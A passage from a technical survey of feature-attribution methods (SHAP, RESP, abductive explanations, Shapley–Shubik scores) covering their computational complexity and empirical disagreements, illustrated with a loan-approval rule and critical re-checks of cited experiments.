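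RESP fails on the empirical distribution, where all four features score 0 although losing the income would certainly overturn the approval. RESP scores income using people who match the applicant on collateral, savings and clean record but may differ in income. The only such person in the records is the customer with all four features, so income appears to make no difference. Contingencies do not help, because they would have to lead to another approved customer, and the records contain none.

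Adding records helps little. Bertossi and colleagues consider 10,000 customers with 30 features, each with ten possible values. For a new customer to have a nonzero score without a contingency, some record must match them on at least 29 features. For a customer drawn at random from all combinations, the probability of this is at most about 3 × 10⁻²⁴. Even with contingencies of up to eight features, it is at most about 1 in 5,000. (The paper prints a figure ten times smaller than its formula gives.) Real customers resemble one another more than random combinations do, so the problem is less extreme in practice. But changing eight features produces a very different customer, so we learn little from it about this one.

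The product distribution suits RESP but can make exact SHAP scores very hard to compute. Bertossi and colleagues prove that the task is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Their proof uses rules made up of requirements, each met by having either of two features. The loan rule nearly fits this form, since it requires income, either collateral or savings, and either collateral or a clean record. An applicant with every feature is always approved, so their SHAP scores add up to 1 minus the rule's average output. For the loan rule the scores add up to 11/16, so the average output is 5/16, and 5 of the 16 possible applicants qualify. A fast way to compute the scores for every such rule would therefore give a fast way to count the feature combinations that satisfy it, which is a known #P-complete problem.

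In their experiments, Bertossi and colleagues used the product distribution for RESP and the empirical distribution for SHAP, so any disagreement they found between the scores may come partly from the distributions and not only from the scores' definitions.

### Leaving out impossible inputs

A symbolic explanation can exclude impossible inputs without a probability distribution if the analyst states which combinations can occur. Suppose the lender accepts collateral only from people with an income. The guarantee no longer has to cover applicants with collateral but no income, so collateral alone is sufficient. The abductive explanations become {collateral} and {income, savings, clean record}. The Shapley–Shubik score of collateral rises from 1/4 to 3/4, while income's falls from 7/12 to 1/12, the same as savings and the clean record.

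This explanation is shorter, but it guarantees the decision only if the constraint holds. If a clerk wrongly records collateral for someone without an income, the rule still refuses the loan. The explanation also leaves out the rule's income check, which matters to an auditor but perhaps not to the applicant.

If nobody can write down the constraints, the analyst can require the guarantee to hold only on a sample, such as the training data. Marques-Silva and colleagues check this by searching each row whose decision differs from the instance's for a fixed feature whose value also differs. If every such row has one, the set of fixed features is sufficient on the sample. The check takes time proportional to the number of rows times the number of features, and the model can stay a black box.

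A set that is sufficient for all inputs is also sufficient on any sample, but not the other way round. In the sample of two customers, savings alone are "sufficient" because the refused customer had none. If the records included shoe size and the two customers had different sizes, the applicant's shoe size would also be an abductive explanation. Sample-based explanations therefore guarantee sufficiency only for the rows in the sample, not for the model's decisions on other inputs.

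### Accepting a stated error

Probabilistic explanations allow errors up to a chosen rate. If all combinations of inputs are equally common, income and savings count as sufficient for approval at a threshold of 75%, even though the lender would refuse one in four applicants who have both.

Such explanations are shorter but can take longer to find. Removing one feature at a time may no longer give a minimal set, because adding a feature can lower the probability. For example, suppose the threshold is 65% and the refused applicant has everything except an income. If the method tries to remove income first, the probability of refusal falls to 50%, so the method keeps income. It then removes the other three features and returns {income}. This set is not minimal, because the lender refuses 69% of all applicants and so the empty set also meets the threshold.

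*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) reviews an earlier proof that finding a minimal probabilistic explanation is NP-hard even for decision trees, for which an ordinary abductive explanation can be found in polynomial time. The paper also proves that the problem is easier for global explanations, which average the probability over all inputs. Adding a feature to a global explanation never lowers this average. Under the loan rule, for example, two random applicants get the same decision 57% of the time, and two with the same income status get the same decision 77% of the time. A minimal global explanation can be found in polynomial time for decision trees, and for any model if the distribution is a fixed dataset. However, it identifies the features that generally predict the lender's decisions, not those that guaranteed a particular applicant's decision.

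### SHAP scores that respect links between features

Conditional SHAP accounts for dependence between features, but in practice an analyst has to estimate that dependence. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) instead enforces definite rules extracted from the database, such as the rule that a person's age determines their life stage.

In one example, a lender refuses a 35-year-old applicant. To estimate the model's output when only the age is fixed, Kernel SHAP may take the other values from a 63-year-old, which creates a 35-year-old whose life stage is "older". Kernel SHAP gives life stage the largest score, 0.23. RelShap sets life stage to "middle" whenever it fixes the age at 35, so the score for life stage drops to 0 and age ranks first.

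Lee and colleagues also tested the methods on a model designed to show the problem. The model's output for every real applicant depends only on whether they are over 50, but the model adds an extra amount when an input's age and life stage conflict. The table shows how often each method's coalitions broke the rule linking age and life stage.

| Method | Coalitions that broke the rule |
|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 31.8% |
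| ManifoldShap, which stays close to the observed data | 5.1% |
| Conditional SHAP | 4.8% |
| RelShap | 0% |

As the extra amount grew, Kernel SHAP ranked life stage above age for more applicants, while RelShap always ranked age first. Across the nine datasets in the main experiments, ordinary estimators broke at least one rule in 64% to 93% of coalitions on average, depending on the estimator and the rules counted. These are proportions of coalitions, so they don't mean that most inputs given to the model were impossible.

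RelShap's 0% follows from its design, and the test favoured RelShap because the test model misbehaved only on impossible inputs. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the explanations on people, and that a false rule inferred from a small dataset would distort the scores. RelShap also loses the guarantee that a feature the model does not use scores 0. If a model used only life stage, fixing the age would still determine the life stage and therefore the output, so age would also get a nonzero score.

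### When exact SHAP scores are cheap

The #P-hardness result covers simple rules, yet exact SHAP scores take only polynomial time for some quite complex models. The difference depends on how easily one can compute the model's expected output. Guy Van den Broeck and co-authors proved that, when features are independent, computing SHAP scores and computing the expected output are equivalent up to polynomial time. In *When is the Computation of a Feature Attribution Method Tractable?*, Barceló, Cominetti and Morgado (2025) extend the result to the Banzhaf version of SHAP and many other indices.

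The idea is to replace the sum over all coalitions with a few well-chosen averages. For income in the loan rule, the total gains from coalitions of zero, one, two and three other features are 5/16, 5/4, 3/2 and 1/2. To find these totals without listing the coalitions, choose a number z and draw each of the other features so that it has the applicant's value with probability (z + 1/2)/(z + 1). The expected gain from income, multiplied by (1 + z)³, then equals

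5/16 + (5/4)z + (3/2)z² + (1/2)z³

With z = 1, each of the other features is present with probability 3/4. Knowing that the applicant has an income raises the probability of approval from 57/128 to 57/64. Multiplying the gain of 57/128 by 8 gives 57/16, the sum of the four totals. Using four values of z in total gives four equations, which determine the totals and therefore the score of 83/192. With n features, the method needs 2n expected values instead of a number that doubles with every feature. The Banzhaf version needs only two, because it gives every coalition the same weight, so z = 1 is enough. Its score for income is 57/128.

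Decision trees suit this method because their expected output is a sum over their branches. In *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (2021), Marcelo Arenas and co-authors extended the polynomial-time result to a large class of logical circuits. In these circuits, the parts joined by an "and" share no features, and the parts joined by an "or" are never true together, so one can multiply probabilities at each "and" and add them at each "or". The loan rule fits this form when written as x₁ ∧ (x₂ ∨ (¬x₂ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₄)), and its expected output is 1/2 × (1/2 + 1/8) = 5/16. Arenas and co-authors also showed that, for some other simple formulas, even approximating the scores to within a given percentage is hard.

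The difficulty of computing SHAP scores also depends on whether the model predicts a number or a class. If a model predicts a number by adding up the outputs of many trees, its scores take polynomial time because of additivity. If the trees instead vote on a class, additivity no longer helps, and computing the scores is #P-hard. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) finds a similar divide for models that add up a separate function of each feature. According to *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025), scores for a vote of trees take polynomial time if the number of trees is fixed, but the exponent can grow with that number.

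Computing time also depends on the version of SHAP. Marzouk and colleagues report that, on an empirical distribution, interventional scores for a decision tree take polynomial time, while conditional scores are NP-hard. To compute conditional scores, Bertossi and colleagues go through coalitions from small to large and stop enlarging one when all the matching records have the same outcome. This still takes exponential time in the worst case, but they handled up to 30 features. For neural networks, exact scores are hard to compute even in simple versions of SHAP.

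### Finding one explanation, or all of them

The removal method finds one abductive explanation using one sufficiency check per feature. For decision trees and several other kinds of model, each check takes polynomial time. For others, the analyst translates the model into logical constraints and uses a solver to search for an input that keeps the fixed values but gets a different decision. If no such input exists, the fixed features are sufficient. For neural networks, this check is NP-complete, according to *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025).

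Finding the smallest explanation is a different problem, and Bassan and colleagues summarise its costs.

| Task | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| one abductive explanation | polynomial | one NP-complete check per feature |
| smallest abductive explanation | NP-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-hard |
| smallest contrastive explanation | polynomial | NP-hard |

Σ₂ᵖ-hard problems are thought to be even harder, because no fast method for solving them is known, even with instant answers to NP questions. The complexity results in the second row also apply to the responsibility index, since its highest score is 1 divided by the size of the smallest abductive explanation.

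The other scores that count abductive explanations need the full list, which can be exponentially long even for a decision tree. MARCO, an algorithm from research on contradictory constraints, builds the list together with that of contrastive explanations:

1. Ask a solver for a set of features that the search has not ruled out. If there is none, stop.
2. Check whether the set is sufficient.
3. If it is, remove unnecessary features until an abductive explanation remains. Record it and rule out every set that contains it.
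4. If it is not, changing the features outside the set can overturn the decision. Remove unnecessary ones from that outside group until a contrastive explanation remains. Record it and rule out every set that shares no feature with it.
5. Return to step 1.

On the loan approval, a run could go as follows:

| Set tried | Sufficient? | Explanation found |
|---|---|---|
| all four features | yes | abductive: income, savings, clean record |
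| collateral, savings, clean record | no | contrastive: income |
| income, collateral, savings | yes | abductive: income, collateral |
| income, savings | no | contrastive: collateral, clean record |
| income, clean record | no | contrastive: collateral, savings |

These five rounds rule out all sixteen sets. Every round finds a new explanation, so the number of rounds depends on the number of explanations, not the number of possible sets. If the analyst stops early, the explanations already found are still correct. The unfinished list gives lower bounds on the Holler–Packel and Deegan–Packel scores, but FFA could be too high or too low because it is a proportion of a total still unknown.

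### Responsibility and the sufficiency game

Computing COUNTER takes only one run of the model for each value of the feature. RESP takes more runs when it needs a contingency. With 30 features of ten values each, trying every contingency of two features for one score takes about 400,000 runs, and trying every contingency of five takes about 120 billion. In their experiments, Bertossi and colleagues limited contingencies to at most one feature, which left 101 of 1,020 high-risk customers without an explanation.

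Causal responsibility is intractable to compute in general, even when every feature is yes-or-no. Suppose an applicant has none of the features, and each requirement in the rule can be met with either of two features. The highest responsibility any feature has for the refusal is then 1 divided by the smallest number of features that would meet every requirement. Under the loan rule, income and collateral are enough, so it is 1/2. With many requirements, finding this smallest number is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard. For decision trees, however, the version of responsibility based on minimal changes takes polynomial time, because all the contrastive explanations can be listed in polynomial time. Huang and colleagues prove that their AxFi scores, which add up contributions from that list, also take polynomial time for decision trees.

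Polynomial-time methods for SHAP do not work for the Shapley–Shubik score, because they compute expected outputs, while this score depends on whether a set of features is sufficient for the decision. Létoffé and colleagues wrote in 2026 that no polynomial-time algorithm for the score was known. They also note that computing Shapley values is #P-complete for weighted votes. A classifier that adds up points and compares the total with a threshold is a weighted vote, so the exact score is hard to compute even for this simple model, although one abductive explanation is easy to find.

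Exact computation remains practical when the vote totals are small. In the loan rule's vote, for example, collateral has two votes and five are needed, so it is critical when the other features in the coalition have three or four. An algorithm can count how many coalitions have each size and vote total without listing them all. Its running time grows with the number of votes, so it is slow when the weights are long decimals.

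### Estimates from random orders

A prototype tool called nuSHAP estimates Shapley–Shubik scores with a sampling algorithm that Javier Castro, Daniel Gómez and Juan Tejada published in 2009. For the sufficiency game, it works as follows:

1. Draw an order of the features at random.
2. Fix the features one at a time in that order, and check after each whether the fixed set is sufficient.
3. Give one point to the feature that first makes the set sufficient.
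4. Repeat this for r orders, then divide each feature's points by r.

In the order savings, income, clean record, collateral, for example, the clean record gets the point. If r is large enough, each estimate is within a chosen error ε of the exact score with probability at least 1 − α. In the experiments that Létoffé and colleagues summarise, ε was 0.0015 and α was 0.015. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, gives a sufficient number of orders:

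r = ln(2/α) / (2ε²)

This comes to about 1.1 million orders, however many features there are, although each order takes longer with more features. Halving the error requires four times as many orders.

The error bound applies to each feature separately. With 784 features, the number of pixels in a small image of a handwritten digit, a 1.5% risk per feature would allow about twelve estimates to miss the bound on average. About 2.6 million orders would be enough to reduce the risk of any miss to 1.5%. Even then, features whose exact scores differ by less than 0.003 could be ranked incorrectly.

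Some properties hold exactly, however few orders are sampled. The estimates add up to 1, because each order awards one point. A logically irrelevant feature gets exactly 0, as Marques-Silva and colleagues emphasise, because adding it never makes a set sufficient. A positive estimate therefore proves that a feature is logically relevant, but a relevant feature can also get 0 if none of the sampled orders gives it the point.

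For complex models, nuSHAP checks sufficiency on a sample of inputs, so these guarantees apply only to that sample. Drawing more feature orders reduces the sampling error but cannot correct for missing customers. With the two customers above, it would bring the estimates closer to 1/4 for each of the four features, not to 7/12 for income. If the records included shoe size, it would get a positive score too.

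### What exact methods can do for neural networks

Exact symbolic methods work only for fairly small neural networks, far smaller than modern language models. *FAME* (2026) describes them as intractable for a ResNet (a common type of image classifier) on CIFAR-10, a dataset of colour photographs only 32 by 32 pixels in size.

*FAME* produces explanations for this network by calculating bounds on its outputs instead of their exact range. If the bounds rule out any other class, the set of fixed features is sufficient. But the bounds can be too wide. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, bounding the two terms of x − x separately gives a range from −1 to 1, although the result is always 0. The method may therefore keep a feature it could safely have removed.

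*Explaining, Fast and Slow* merges neurons that behave similarly to get a smaller network that is quicker to check. The merging ensures that any set of features proved sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. If the smaller network is too crude to show that a feature is unnecessary, the method refines the network. The guarantee covers only inputs within a chosen distance of the instance.

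Both methods still guarantee sufficient explanations, but those based on bounds may not be minimal. A non-minimal explanation can contain a logically irrelevant feature, and a score that counted such explanations could give that feature credit.

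## How much the scores disagree on trained models

Most experiments that compare scores on trained models estimate the scores rather than compute them exactly. Two scores can therefore differ because they measure different things, because they use different distributions, or because one of the estimates is inaccurate. To show that one score is wrong, an experimenter needs a correct answer to compare it with, and in most of these experiments the choice of that answer is open to dispute.

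### A credit model with its own explanation

In 2020, Bertossi and colleagues ran an early comparison of RESP and SHAP on data from the FICO challenge, a public competition about explaining credit risk. The data cover about 10,000 people, with 23 features for each, and the model predicts who will pay more than 90 days late. The model's first layer sorts the features into ten groups, such as delinquency, and calculates a risk for each group. The second layer combines the ten risks.

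An earlier team had designed an explanation to go with this model, and Bertossi and colleagues used it as their standard. It picks the two groups that add most to the predicted risk, and then the top two features in each. (They had to rebuild the model from an incomplete description.)

One study explained 1,020 predictions of late payment with a built-in explanation, RESP and SHAP, and compared the top four features under each method. It measured overlap with the Jaccard coefficient, which divides the number of features in both sets by the number in either. Two sets of four score 1/7 if they share one feature and 1/3 if they share two. The average was 0.276 for the built-in explanation and RESP, 0.213 for the built-in explanation and SHAP, and 0.263 for RESP and SHAP. Two random sets of four out of 23 features would average 0.11.

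The paper's introduction calls RESP "very close" to the built-in explanation, which is hard to reconcile with an average of between one and two shared features. The description fits the top-ranked feature better, since RESP and the built-in explanation both most often ranked the time since the last credit inquiry first, while SHAP never did. RESP's top four features included at least one from the built-in explanation for about 96% of the people it could explain, compared with 88.5% of all 1,020 people for SHAP.

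Bertossi and colleagues suspect that SHAP scores for credit inquiries are low because of the distribution used to compute them. People with any given value of this feature were about equally likely to pay late or on time, so learning it first barely changes the average. Once several other features are known, almost no records match the person, so learning it last adds nothing either. The product distribution, which they used for RESP, does not have this shortage of matching records.

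The built-in explanation is also a debatable standard. For one person, raising the external risk estimate from 61 to 81 would have reversed the prediction. The built-in explanation ranked two delinquency features above that estimate, although changing either of them alone would not have reversed the prediction. Bertossi and colleagues count this in RESP's favour, which is reasonable for a reader who wants to know what would change the decision. But it means the built-in explanation is not simply the right answer, so agreement with it is weak evidence that a score is right.

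The paper's second dataset, of 284,807 credit card transactions, had no built-in explanation. Sorting each measurement into ranges made the scores computable. RESP's most frequent top features stayed much the same with 10 to 500 ranges, while SHAP's top features became more evenly spread as the ranges got narrower and fewer records matched. The paper reports that RESP and SHAP shared at least two of their top four features in 85% of cases, with an average Jaccard coefficient of 0.22. These figures can't both be right, because sharing two of four features gives a coefficient of 1/3, so the average would be at least 0.28 even if the other 15% of cases shared none.

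For comparison, the paper's appendix tests exact SHAP scores against Kernel SHAP's estimates on the credit data. Their average Jaccard coefficient was only 0.44, and in 58% of cases they shared at most two of the top four features. Kernel SHAP took 0.78 seconds per person, while the exact computation took 19.8. Bertossi and colleagues attribute the gap in scores to approximation, but part of it may arise because Kernel SHAP fills in unknown features from records that don't have to match the person's known features.

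### Treating one score as the standard

In 2023, Yu and colleagues measured how far LIME and SHAP scores were from FFA, the proportion of abductive explanations that contain a feature. Across their datasets, the error, defined as the total difference over all features, ranged from 1.39 to 5.13 for LIME and from 1.40 to 4.76 for SHAP. They also compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, and rank-biased overlap, explained below. In one example, FFA and LIME both ranked highest a feature recording that a person was Asian, while SHAP gave it very little weight. On images, LIME and SHAP took less than a second, but listing abductive explanations for ten seconds already gave a closer estimate of FFA than either.

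"Error" here means distance from FFA, so any score with a different purpose will have some error. On the loan rule, FFA gives income 1 and the other three features 1/2 each. If we scale the SHAP scores so that income also gets 1, they differ from FFA by a total of 0.91. The Shapley–Shubik scores, scaled in the same way, differ by 0.79, although they are computed from the same sufficient sets as FFA. The experiment shows that LIME and SHAP are poor substitutes for FFA, but not that FFA is the better guide to importance.

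### Overlap among the top five features

The largest comparison so far, which Marques-Silva and colleagues published in 2025, involves nuSHAP, the prototype that estimates Shapley–Shubik scores. They trained models on eleven datasets and explained 50 predictions on each, or 20 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They recorded the inputs that the SHAP software generated and used nuSHAP to check sufficiency on the same inputs. Létoffé and colleagues summarised the comparison in 2026.

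Their measure, rank-biased overlap (RBO), compares two rankings from the top down. Let A_d be the proportion of features that the two top-d lists share. With the settings they chose, a persistence of 0.5 and a depth of 5,

RBO = A₁/2 + A₂/4 + A₃/8 + A₄/16 + A₅/32

First place therefore counts most in RBO. On the loan rule, SHAP and Shapley–Shubik both rank income first and collateral second, with savings and the clean record tied for third. RBO is 0.94 if the software breaks the tie the same way in both lists. If it breaks the tie differently, A₃ falls to 2/3 and RBO to 0.90.

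The table shows the average RBO between nuSHAP and SHAP, once with SHAP's features ordered by score and once with them ordered by absolute value. The values for random orders come from the formula, and the last two columns give the average seconds per prediction.

| Dataset | Model | Features | RBO, by score | RBO, by absolute value | RBO of random orders | SHAP (s) | nuSHAP (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
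| adult | logistic regression | 14 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| corral | logistic regression | 6 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| iris | decision tree | 4 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| mux6 | decision tree | 6 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| connect_4 | nearest neighbours | 42 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 21.7 | 4.5 |
| spambase | nearest neighbours | 57 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
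| spectf | nearest neighbours | 44 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| clean1 | boosted trees | 166 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 6.8 | 2.7 |
| coil2000 | boosted trees | 85 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| dna | boosted trees | 180 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 23.0 | 4.5 |
| MNIST | neural network | 784 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 281.3 | 48.9 |

On ten of the eleven datasets, the average similarity between the two tools' feature orders is higher than random orders would give, usually several times higher. Both papers conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the tools, but this is true only of MNIST. The high value for iris is weaker evidence of agreement because iris has only four features. Any two top-four lists therefore contain the same features, and any two top-three lists share at least two, so even opposite orders score 0.15.

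RBO can't reach 1 with these settings, although Marques-Silva and colleagues find it surprising that it never does. The weights add up to 31/32, so identical rankings score 0.97, or 0.94 when there are only four features. The highest values on corral, iris and mux6 equal these maximums, so the two tools sometimes produced identical rankings.

The formula also lets us bound how often the tools agreed on the most important feature. Two lists with the same first feature score at least 0.69, even if they share nothing else, while two lists with different first features score at most 0.47. The average of 0.84 on iris therefore means that the first feature matched in at least 40 of the 50 cases. On coil2000, it matched in at most three of the 50 when SHAP's features were ordered by score. On MNIST, no image had an RBO above 0.06, so the tools never chose the same top pixel.

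Some of the disagreement must come from estimation. When a decision has only one abductive explanation, the features in that explanation all have equal Shapley–Shubik scores, and nuSHAP's sampling error puts them in a random order. Suppose both tools agree on which three of a model's six features matter, but order those three at random, and the other three as well. RBO would then average 0.54, about the same as on corral.

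The noise is worse on MNIST, where the Shapley–Shubik scores of the 784 pixels average 0.0013, less than the error of 0.0015 that nuSHAP allows. SHAP generated about 2,930 inputs per image, or fewer than four per pixel, whereas Štrumbelj and Kononenko needed about a thousand draws per feature for a reasonably low error. The top five pixels might change if either tool were run again.

The results for corral and mux6 may be the most informative. Each dataset has six yes-or-no features and so only 64 possible inputs, and SHAP's sample contained nearly all of them. Missing inputs therefore cannot explain much of the disagreement on these two datasets. They might explain more on the larger datasets, because they can also move nuSHAP's ranking away from the true Shapley–Shubik ranking.

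Ranking features by score instead of absolute value can make a great deal of difference, as the dna row shows. For the loan applicant who has everything except an income, the missing income has the largest SHAP score in absolute value but the lowest signed score if approval counts as 1. Ranking by signed score therefore puts income last, while Shapley–Shubik puts it first. With the other three features in the same order, the RBO between the two lists is 0.27.

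nuSHAP was faster on six datasets and slower on five. It worked on inputs that SHAP had already generated, so its times may understate what it would need alone.

Methods with no connection to symbolic explanations also disagree. *Evaluating Tree Explanation Methods for Anomaly Reasoning* (2020) compared SHAP's method for trees with TreeInterpreter and found a median RBO of 0.65 for the top five features. That figure is not directly comparable with those in the table, because RBO depends on the persistence. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features for predicting credit risk, but Kendall's tau for the order of those eight was only 0.43. SHAP ranked LIME's top feature eleventh. These rankings were averages for the model as a whole, which can hide larger disagreements about individual people.

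### Models with a known answer

An experimenter who builds a model knows which features it uses and can check the scores against them. Biradar and colleagues did this in 2023 with models that based nearly all their predictions about real people on race or gender, but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate. A good explanation should rank race or gender first for most people.

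The first dataset, Compas, describes 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida. The table shows how often each method ranked race first. Biradar and colleagues used one model to test LIME and another to test SHAP.

| Method | Model built to mislead LIME | Model built to mislead SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0% | – |
| SHAP | – | 41.6% |
| Holler–Packel | 84.5% | 86.7% |
| Deegan–Packel | 84.5% | 86.7% |
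| responsibility index | 92.1% | 94.6% |

On a second dataset, with 1,000 German loan applicants, LIME and SHAP never ranked gender first, while the three scores based on abductive explanations did so for at least 87% of people.

The responsibility index looks best partly because Biradar and colleagues let several features tie for first place. In the SHAP test on Compas, the index also ranked each of two features unrelated to race first for about 60% of the defendants, compared with only about 15% for the two counting scores. An auditor using the index would have seen race at the top, but often tied with features that played no part in the decision.

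The experiment used models built to exploit weaknesses in LIME and SHAP, so it does not measure how often ordinary models would mislead them, or test whether someone could build a model to mislead the other scores. It does show that an auditor who suspects a lender of hiding discrimination should not rely on those two tools alone. The weakness comes from the artificial inputs and not from Shapley's formula, so a version of SHAP that averaged only over realistic inputs should be harder to mislead in this way.

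Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026), in *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*, tested SHAP against an even simpler known answer. Their networks classify handwritten digits with neurons that send all-or-nothing pulses, and each connection has a weight of 0 or 1, or in some networks −1, 0 or 1. If all of a pixel's connections to the hidden layer have weight 0, the pixel cannot affect the output. The researchers treated a pixel as relevant according to SHAP if its score was further from zero than a fixed threshold, and checked how many of those pixels had only zero-weight connections.

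| Inputs sampled | Time (s) | Relevant pixels with no working connection |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.7 | 57% |
| 100,000 | 38.3 | 46% |
| 1,000,000 | 173.6 | 37% |

The paper's headline figure of 47% is the average of these three rows, so it depends on which sample sizes the researchers tried.

A pixel with no working connection never affects the output, so its exact SHAP score is zero if the inputs are independent. The nonzero scores are therefore estimation errors, which is why their share falls as the sample grows. The logically irrelevant features in the theoretical counterexamples, by contrast, have exact SHAP scores that are not zero.

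Some estimators, such as the sampling method of Štrumbelj and Kononenko, would not make this error. That method runs the model twice on inputs that differ only in the feature being scored. The two outputs are the same for an ignored pixel, so its estimated score is exactly zero after any number of draws. Kernel SHAP instead fits all the scores at once, and sampling error can give ignored pixels nonzero scores. Some of the networks also turn images into pulses at random, which could have a similar effect.

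The percentages also depend on the threshold. With 784 pixels, a low threshold lets through many small errors, while a higher one would remove more of them but also some pixels that matter. An analyst who wants a list of relevant pixels from SHAP has to choose a threshold, whereas an abductive explanation needs none and never includes an ignored pixel. However, the explanations that Kar and colleagues found were long, averaging between 98 and 437 pixels depending on the network, and each took from about three minutes to an hour to compute.

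### When two scores must rank features alike

Azúa and Bertossi (2025), in *Alignment of Explanation Scores in Data Management*, call two scores aligned if they never rank two items in opposite orders. Ties are allowed, so a score that gives every item the same value is aligned with every other score. For a common kind of database query, which combines rows from several tables and uses each table once, they found a test based on the query's form. If a query passes, responsibility and the causal-effect score, which equals the Banzhaf score, are aligned on every database. If it fails, the two scores rank some pair of rows in opposite orders on at least one database, provided that some other rows are treated as fixed.

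Game theorists study the same question as ordinal equivalence. One simple case covers the loan rule. Suppose feature i can always replace feature j, meaning that whenever adding j would make a set sufficient, adding i would too. Subtracting one feature's score from the other's gives

score(i) − score(j) = Σ (w_s + w_{s+1}) × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j})]

The sum runs over all sets S that contain neither feature, s is the size of S, and w_s is the weight the score gives to a coalition of that size. The bracketed terms are never negative, and both Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf use positive weights, so the two scores rank i and j the same way, including ties.

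If the rule is a weighted vote, a feature with more votes can always replace one with fewer, so the two scores rank all the features alike. The loan rule is such a vote. SHAP also gives this ranking for an applicant who has every feature, if the features are independent and each is present in half of all applicants. The bracket in SHAP's game is then half the average difference in output between applicants who have i but not j and those who have j but not i, which is also never negative. The Holler–Packel index doesn't always give this ranking, since it can rank a feature that guarantees the decision alone below one that doesn't.

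Even Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf can disagree about two features when neither can always replace the other. One of Azúa and Bertossi's databases gives the same game as a lender that approves anyone with either a guarantor and at least one of two references, or at least one of two incomes and at least one of four assets. The applicant has all nine features.

| Score | Each reference | Each asset |
|---|---|---|
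| Shapley–Shubik | 0.060 | 0.067 |
| Banzhaf | 0.074 | 0.059 |
| causal responsibility | 1/4 | 1/5 |

The Banzhaf score is the probability that a feature is critical when each of the others is present with probability 1/2. The Shapley–Shubik score averages this probability of being critical over all presence probabilities from 0 to 1. If each of the other features is present with probability 1/10, an asset is critical 14% of the time and a reference only 8%, because an asset can pair with either of two incomes and the other assets are rarely present to replace it. At 1/2, at least one other asset is usually present, and a reference is critical more often than an asset. Both scores come from the same game and satisfy duality and consistency with logical relevance, so those properties do not determine whether references or assets mattered more.

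Theory gives little reason to expect the scores to agree on trained models, because these models are rarely simple votes and their features are rarely independent and evenly split.

### What disagreement leaves open

Marques-Silva and colleagues conclude that SHAP's rankings were misleading in almost all of their tests. The tests support this only if one already accepts the sufficiency game as the measure of importance. A defender of SHAP could conclude from the same table that nuSHAP's rankings were wrong. In the earlier example with 100 branches, SHAP ranks income far above the branch, while Shapley–Shubik ranks them equally, and both calculations are correct.

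The experiments with a known answer avoid this problem, but they test narrower claims. When inputs are independent, a nonzero score for a pixel the model does not use is a mistake under any of the definitions. Most disagreements on ordinary models are about features that do affect the output, and the definitions differ on how to score those features.

Neither the experiments in this section nor Štrumbelj and Kononenko's study of students measured whether people made better decisions with one score than with another. A more useful study would give different groups different scores for the same predictions and then set them several tasks. For the loan applicant, these could include predicting whether the loan would still be approved without the savings, choosing which documents would be enough to secure approval, and judging which features made approval more likely than average. The best score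 may well differ by task, and we cannot tell from the overlap between two rankings which task a reader has in mind.
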